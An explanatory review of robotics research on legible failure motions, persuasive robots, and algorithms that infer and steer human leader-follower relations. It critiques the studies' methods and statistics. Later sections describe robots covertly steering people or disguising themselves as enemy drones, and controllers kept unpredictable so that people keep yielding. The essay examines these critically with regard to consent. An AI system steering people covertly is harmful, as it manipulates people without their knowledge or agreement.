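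$$c(\xi) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\|\xi_1-\xi_0\|^2 + \dots + \|\xi_T-\xi_{T-1}\|^2\Big)$$

while its hand stays at $x_f$ throughout and it collides with nothing. The first term measures how much the motion differs from a successful one, in which the hand would go from $x_f$ to $x_d$. The second penalizes large jumps between one position and the next, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Since the hand cannot move, Kwon and colleagues had to decide what should resemble a success. They tried three answers: the joint angles change as they would have in a success, each part of the arm moves as that part would have, or the other parts of the robot move as the *hand* would have. They combined these with three ways of comparing an actual movement $v_1$ with a desired one $v_2$. Squared distance asks for the same direction and size. The dot product rewards large movements in roughly the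 right direction. The third measure generalizes the dot product:

$$d(v_1,v_2) = -\|v_1\|\,\|v_2\|\,(\cos\theta)^k$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two movements, and a lower $d$ is better. With $k = 1$ this is the dot product, and a movement 60 degrees off course scores half as much as an equally large one in the right direction. With $k = 3$ it scores an eighth as much. The exponent $k$ has to be odd because, if it were even, a movement in exactly the wrong direction would score as well as one in the right direction.

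| What the robot copies | Comparison | Lifting a heavy cup | Pushing an immovable shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the hand | Generalized dot product | Elbow rises | Body moves towards the shelf |
| Movement of the hand | Squared distance | Elbow rises | Barely moves |
| Movement of the hand | Dot product | Exaggerated, elbow twists inwards | Body moves towards the shelf |
| Movement of each body part | Generalized dot product | Clear | Swings to the left |
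| Joint angles | Generalized dot product | Elbow drops | Backs away, as if pulling |

Copying the hand with the generalized dot product was the only combination in the table that worked for both tasks. Copying each body part can fail in the shelf task. In a successful push, the arm straightens and the elbow moves inwards, so a robot that copies the elbow swings sideways. The hand's forward movement makes the motion look like a push, and the shoulder and base can imitate that movement. The same combination also produced readable motions for a locked cabinet, a locked door handle and a shelf that would not slide sideways. However, these results are the researchers' own judgments of a simulated PR2 robot. They describe five of the nine possible combinations, and no participants compared them.

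After each attempt, the robot rewinds the motion and tries again, making three attempts in all. In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, participants who already knew the goal and the problem rated different versions of the motion. They preferred a fast attempt with a slower rewind and found three attempts clearer than one.

### What viewers understood

For the main study, Kwon and colleagues recruited 120 people on Mechanical Turk, 24 for each of the five tasks. Half watched the optimized motion, and the rest watched the robot repeatedly back off and return to the point where it got stuck, at the same speeds and with the same number of repetitions. In the optimized group, 95% picked the correct goal out of four, compared with 60% of the others. The optimized group also described the goal better in their own words (p = .0003). The gains were largest for the two pushing tasks, probably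 because a hand reaching for a cup already makes the goal clear.

People found the cause harder to work out. The correct cause had an average rank of 1.98 with the optimized motion and 3.02 with repeated failure. If participants ranked all five causes, random guessing would give an average of 3, so those who saw repeated failure did no better than chance. The optimized motion was not entirely clear either. One of the other causes was that the robot was not strong enough, which looks the same as a cup that is too heavy. But if everyone had put those two first in random order, the average would have been 1.5, better than the 1.98 observed.

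Participants then saw the other version and rated both robots. They were more willing to help the robot with the optimized motion and to work with it in future, and they found it more trustworthy and a better teammate (all p < .0001). Participants were comparing two videos of a robot failing, and none of them had to help it.

### Asking for an action or correcting a belief

A command succeeds if the person does what the robot asks, whether or not they understand why. A robot that acts out its failure doesn't request a particular action, so someone who realizes that the cup is too heavy can lift it, empty it or leave it where it is. The 100% who turned the table and the 95% who recognized the goal therefore can't be compared directly.

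The weakness of commands is that people can follow them without understanding the reason. The robot in the table task was right by design, and no one tested what people would do if it were wrong. Some participants invented reasons for the command, such as "it was easier for me to move than for him". A partner who obeys for an imagined reason is unlikely to notice a mistake. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed an emergency guide robot during a simulated fire alarm, even though half of them had seen it navigate badly. A command at least makes clear what the robot is trying to get people to do, unlike some other ways a robot can steer a team. The camera explanation may be the better choice when there is time for it, because it persuaded nearly as many people as the command, and a partner who knew that the camera was broken could have objected.

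The researchers wrote HERB's lines in advance, but a robot with a language model can make up its own arguments. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, gave a Pepper robot a language model and had it argue with 12 people about how to divide money between charities and lessons between school subjects, and how much of each ingredient to put in a meal. Pepper argued for whichever option a person had given the least. The paper concludes that such robots can influence people's decisions, but that their success depends heavily on context. Participants liked polite suggestions backed by reasons, and wanted arguments tailored more to them. With only 12 people, the pilot study could not show how strong the effect is.

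Movement is less precise than language. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Accuracy was 14% with no signal, 44% with body movement, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. The comparison favours words because "TURNING LEFT" practically gives the answer and because the researchers had not optimized the movements. People were more accurate but slightly less confident with body movement than with no signal, so they may not act on what they have correctly understood.

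Kwon and colleagues' method also covers only tasks in which something blocks the hand, so it cannot express that the robot failed to grasp an object or doesn't recognize it. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed arm movements for a robot that is physically able to do a task but unsure of what it perceives. For every movement, viewers chose the intended state, such as curiosity or hesitance, more often than any other, though a hesitant movement does not show what the robot is unsure about.

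In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) found that a robot can learn more from people's demonstrations if it names what it is unsure about. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a mug by guiding it through the movement. When the robot named a specific uncertainty, such as the distance to keep from a laptop, the demonstrations improved what it learned. When it asked for help without guidance or showed its current behaviour first, the demonstrations made what it learned slightly worse. People who only watched the robot often misjudged what it had failed to learn. The benefit of naming the uncertainty disappeared unless the robot also assumed that people were attending to what it had named and gave that part of their demonstrations more weight. Participants did not clearly prefer the explanation. Five chose it, five chose seeing the robot's own attempt, and two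 chose no guidance.

An acted-out failure can also look staged, and in a sense it is, because the robot has already detected that it can't lift the cup. In *ELEGNT* (2025), a lamp-like robot stretched towards a note it could not reach before displaying a failure message. One participant thought it "seemed to struggle", while another said its use of momentum "seems fake".

Any goodwill a robot earns this way may be lost if it fails again. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which tested robots on construction-style tasks, trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failed one. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again, compared with 63% after two.

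## Leading or distracting a team of people

A robot could model each team member separately, as HERB modeled its one partner, but Stanford AI Lab explains that this becomes too slow to do while several people are moving. The robot could also learn what to do by watching whole teams, though it might then need retraining whenever someone joined or left. *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead has the robot estimate who is following whom. Li, Kwon and Sadigh published a longer version under the same title in 2021, adding a second game and a few tests with real people.

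### Who is following whom

In the main game, players try to reach stationary goals on a flat field. At each step, a player moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. The team captures a goal when all the players reach it, so they have to settle on the same one without discussing it.

To teach the robot what following looks like, the researchers recruited pairs of people and told each player to move towards either a goal or the other player. This produced 186 games. They also simulated 5,000 games for each possible arrangement of leaders and followers, for a total of 15,000 games with two players and 35,000 with three. In the simulated games, each human moved towards its assigned leader and steered away from anything else that came close.

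A neural network then learned to score every possible leader of each player. One part of the network compares a player's path with another player's, and the other compares it with a goal. Each comparison gives a number for how strongly player $i$ seems to be following $j$, which can be a player or a goal. The network turns these numbers into probabilities with the Noisy Rational formula, using them in place of rewards and setting $\theta$ to 1. The resulting leadership score, $w_{i,j}$, is the estimated probability that $i$ is following $j$. For a larger team, the robot runs the same two parts on more pairs, without retraining.

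The leader-follower graph keeps one arrow for each player, or agent, normally the one with the highest score. The arrows may not form a loop, because agents who only follow each other have no destination. Suppose a team of three has these scores:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 follows | – | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Agent 2 follows | 0.7 | – | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
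| Agent 3 follows | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The robot draws the strongest arrows first, from agent 2 to agent 1 (0.7) and from agent 3 to agent 1 (0.6). Agent 1's highest score is for agent 2 (0.5), but that arrow would close a loop, so the robot draws one from agent 1 to its next-highest option, goal A (0.4). Agent 1 now has two followers, which makes it the most influential leader. The robot also infers that all three agents are heading for A, since agents 2 and 3 are following agent 1. To get the team to go to B instead, the robot should try to influence agent 1.

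Li and colleagues don't specify the order in which the robot handles the agents, and the order can change the answer. If the robot started with agent 1, it would draw the arrow to agent 2. Agent 2 could then no longer follow agent 1 and would get goal A instead, with a score of 0.2. Agents 1 and 2 would have one direct follower each, so there would be no single most influential leader. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.168 for the first graph and 0.06 for this one, so taking the strongest arrows first works better here.

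The method does not always find the most probable graph, although Li and colleagues call the result the "maximum likelihood" graph. Suppose two agents most probably follow each other, with scores of 0.7 and 0.65, and their next-best options score 0.3 and 0.15 respectively. Keeping the 0.7 arrow gives 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, which is lower than the 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195 from keeping the 0.65 arrow.

### How accurate the graph is

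In games with three real people, the best version of the network got 63% of the arrows right, against 29% for random guessing. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all three arrows right only about 25% of the time. Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat. Players were told to move towards their leaders, so a rule that picks whatever a player is heading for might do well, but the researchers did not test one.

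A network trained on simulated two-player games had 68% accuracy on games between two real people, and further training on the 186 human games raised this to only 69%. On simulated five-player games, the same training lowered accuracy from 41% to 28%. Li and colleagues used a network trained only on simulated games for the robot's attempts at influence.

Because the researchers assigned the leaders, the human games show how people behave when asked to follow. In a real team, people may be undecided, or may follow someone briefly and then change their minds, and researchers would have no assigned leader to check the graph against.

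### How the robot picks a move

Before each step, the robot considers its possible moves. For each one, it predicts where everyone will be a few steps later and recalculates the leadership scores. It then picks the move with the best predicted result. Writing $r$ for the robot and $i^*$ for the most influential leader, the quantities it maximizes are:

| Task | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Get agent $i$ to follow the robot | $w_{i,r}$ |
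| Distract the team from goal $g$ | $w_{i^*,r} - w_{i^*,g}$ |
| Lead the team to the best goal $g^*$ | $w_{i^*,g^*}$ |

The method's weakness is that it predicts people will keep their current speed and direction whatever the robot does. A move can therefore change the predicted scores without changing anyone's predicted path. If someone is already walking to goal A, the robot can raise its own score by getting in front of them, because they will then look like a follower. The method selects positions in which people appear to follow the robot. Whether they actually do depends on how they react to it, which the method doesn't model.

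### Three tasks with simulated teams

Li and colleagues tested all three tasks on simulated humans. Each one headed for a weighted mix of its own goal (0.6) and the center of the crowd (0.4). The robot could move five units per step and the humans only one, so it could easily overtake them.

In the first task, the robot tried to get one simulated human to follow it. Its leadership score averaged 73% over ten runs, compared with 26% for a robot that moved at random. But the robot was maximizing this same score, so the result shows only that it can produce movements that its own network classifies as following. An independent measure, such as how far the simulated human strayed from its goal, would have been more convincing.

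In the distraction task, the robot tried to make the game last as long as possible. Blocking one player was not enough, because the team could capture a goal with one human missing. Li and colleagues ran 50 games in each of seven settings, and a graph-based strategy performed best in every setting. With three simulated humans and two goals, games lasted an average of 305 steps when the robot targeted the nearest human, 286 when it targeted the inferred leader, and 231 when it tried to block a human chosen at random.

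Blocking a random human worked better than targeting the inferred leader in four of the seven settings, and targeting the nearest human worked better in six. The paper's claim that the graph-based strategies consistently outperformed the others is therefore not quite right. The result is not surprising, because the simulated humans were all subject to the same pull towards the crowd and none followed a particular teammate, so the team had no real leader to infer.

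Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The paper gives what it calls a standard deviation for each average, typically around 50 steps, but these figures are almost certainly standard errors. One is under 10 steps, which is far too small a standard deviation for games that start from random positions on a field 500 units wide. If they are standard errors, the gaps between the best graph-based strategy and the best simple one are hard to distinguish from chance.

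In the cooperative task, only the robot knew which goal was best, and it succeeded if the team captured that goal first. The table gives successes per 100 games, again with three simulated humans.

| Robot's strategy | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | Total of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, nearest human | 59 | 38 | 29 | 27 | 22 | 175 |
| Graph, inferred leader | 57 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 19 | 168 |
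| Go straight to the best goal | 60 | 42 | 28 | 24 | 21 | 175 |
| Move at random | 55 | 35 | 24 | 21 | 20 | 155 |
| Go to the human farthest from the best goal | 47 | 29 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 133 |

At a success rate of about 30%, two equally good strategies would differ by 13 or more successes about once in 20 comparisons. The graph-based strategy has only one lead clearly larger than that, 32 to 17 over the weakest strategy at four goals. Li and colleagues write that the graph's advantage grows with the number of goals, but at six goals it leads the strategy of going straight to the best goal by only one game, and the two are tied across all 500 games. Its lead over random movement, 175 to 155, is also within the range of chance. A team that picked a goal at random would be right 50% of the time with two goals and 17% with six, so no strategy had much influence on where these teams went.

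### Games with real people

It is hard to tell from earlier research whether real people would follow such a robot. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) describes inconsistent findings on whether people conform to groups of robots, and cites a study in which robots introduced as leaders were not necessarily seen as leaders. Robots have changed group behavior in other ways. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) describes an experiment by Tennent and colleagues in which a microphone-shaped robot improved three-person discussions by encouraging the quieter members.

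Li and colleagues did test their robot on people in a second game, where the players form a chain of predators and prey. Agent 1 hunts agent 2, agent 2 hunts agent 3 while avoiding agent 1, and so on. The robot joins without knowing the order and has to work out who is at the top of the chain, then hunt that player. All the simulated players moved at the same speed, which made this a fairer contest than the first game. The network was also much more accurate, correctly identifying 96% of predator-prey relationships in human data.

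Over six games with three people, the graph-based robot spent an average of 231 time steps touching the top predator. A robot that moved towards the center of the group averaged 137, and one that moved at random averaged 7. With two people, the center-seeking robot averaged 657 steps and the graph-based robot averaged 230. Li and colleagues treat this as a special case because a robot standing between two players blocks the hunter. Most of those games ended in a standoff, and the high average came from only two of the six.

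These averages may not all cover six games. If they did, and each game was counted in whole time steps, their decimals could only be .00, .17, .33, .50, .67 or .83. The graph-based robot's averages fit this pattern, but none of the four averages for the comparison robots do. The game measures how well a robot can identify and catch someone, which is different from getting a team to change its plans.

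When five people played, some formed alliances with players who were neither their predator nor their prey. The graph cannot represent these alliances because it scores each pair separately and allows only one kind of arrow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the pairwise approach weakens as groups grow, that errors in the graph carry over into the robot's plans, and that they relied heavily on simulated humans. They also demonstrated the cooperative task on small tabletop robots, one running their program and the others controlled by people, but reported no success rates.

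### Steering people without telling them

Li and colleagues suggest two uses for such a robot. In one, a quadcopter that has learned where survivors are but cannot communicate directly leads a rescue team to them. In the other, "military drones masquerading as enemy drones" keep an enemy team from reaching its goal. Stanford AI Lab's account illustrates the second task with a game of capture-the-flag. The helpful and hostile robots use the same method and differ only in the quantity they maximize, so the people who deploy them must set any limits on how the method is used.

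There is a reasonable case for the rescue drone. People often lead others just by setting off in a direction, and the drone knows something that could save lives. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which examines robots that adapt to their users, does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) suggests that open manipulation is ethical if people knowingly choose to take part in something they expect to change their behavior. Rescuers could agree before a mission that the drone may try to lead them. The disguised military drones could never meet this condition, and defending them would require a separate argument about deceiving an enemy.

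But agreeing in advance may not be enough. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that people may be unable to resist their social responses to a robot even when they know how it works. They cite an experiment in which a robot got people to pour orange juice over a plant. They focus mainly on robots with faces, voices or other lifelike features, which a drone may lack, but they note that people attribute intentions even to a moving stick.

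The graph also makes consent harder because the robot influences one person to change course and the others follow. They may not realize that the robot had anything to do with it. If its sensors are wrong, they have no reason to question the new direction, whereas a rescuer who hears a drone announce where the survivors are can ask how it knows.

In the simulations, a robot that went straight to the best goal succeeded just as often as one that steered the team covertly. Going straight to the goal also lets everyone see where the robot is heading and decide whether to follow, which makes covert steering harder to defend.

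### When people get used to the robot

The simulated humans in these experiments always react the same way, but real people learn. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), people learned within 12 encounters to disregard robots that used existing methods of influence. People also differ. In *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022), a robot learned how its current partner reacted to the way it passed blocks, and it got participants to build its target tower in fewer than 35 interactions.

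Sagheb and colleagues' solution was to have the robot plan for how each action would change the person's later behavior. In one study, 11 people repeatedly crossed a room while a drone tried to cross their path first. A drone that switched unpredictably between bold and cautious crossings spent less time backing away than one with a fixed rule for giving way. In another study, 20 people drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one. A controller that planned this way could still slow them down or cross ahead of them after 30 encounters, while an ordinary controller with random noise added could not. Participants also found the new controller harder to predict, which seems to largely explain why it kept working.

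That unpredictability has a cost. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, found that it reduced safety margins and made people trust the robot less. Their controller gives one cost to losing influence and another to behaving erratically, and minimizes

$$\beta\, C_{\text{influence}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In repeated lane merges it performed about as well as controllers that rely on unpredictability, and participants trusted it significantly more. But trust in this formula means that people can anticipate the robot's movements. A car could score well on that and still never reveal that it was trying to make them yield.

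These studies involved one person at a time. Sagheb and colleagues call influencing several people at once an open question, six years after Kwon and colleagues published their first paper on it.

Roles can also change during a single encounter. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, simulated an autonomous car and a human driver approaching an intersection. When the driver began as the leader, the car got there first in 88% of runs if it tried to change the driver's role, and in none if it didn't. This depended on the car assigning a 100% probability to the driver switching roles. At 95%, it always gave way, because the remaining uncertainty conflicted with its 2% limit on safety risk. The simulated driver ran on the same model that the car used to predict it, so real drivers may be much harder to persuade.

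A robot can also influence people to understand them. If two goals lie in the same direction, watching someone walk won't show which one they want until the routes separate. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) had robots steer people towards situations where different goals call for different next moves. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this approach identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. A similar step might help a robot check its leader-follower graph before acting on it.

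Openly leading even one person remains difficult. In *LeadVLA* (2026), Zeng, Ye and colleagues trained a robot to guide a designated person along a set route, slowing down or waiting when that person stops. It succeeded in 39.6% of benchmark trials on average, but in only 4% of those with other people nearby and repeated obstructions, where human operators with the same information succeeded in 75%. In real-world trials with a humanoid robot, it succeeded in 16 of 20 on a clear route with no bystanders, and in 4 of 20 with a bystander and a partly obstructed route.
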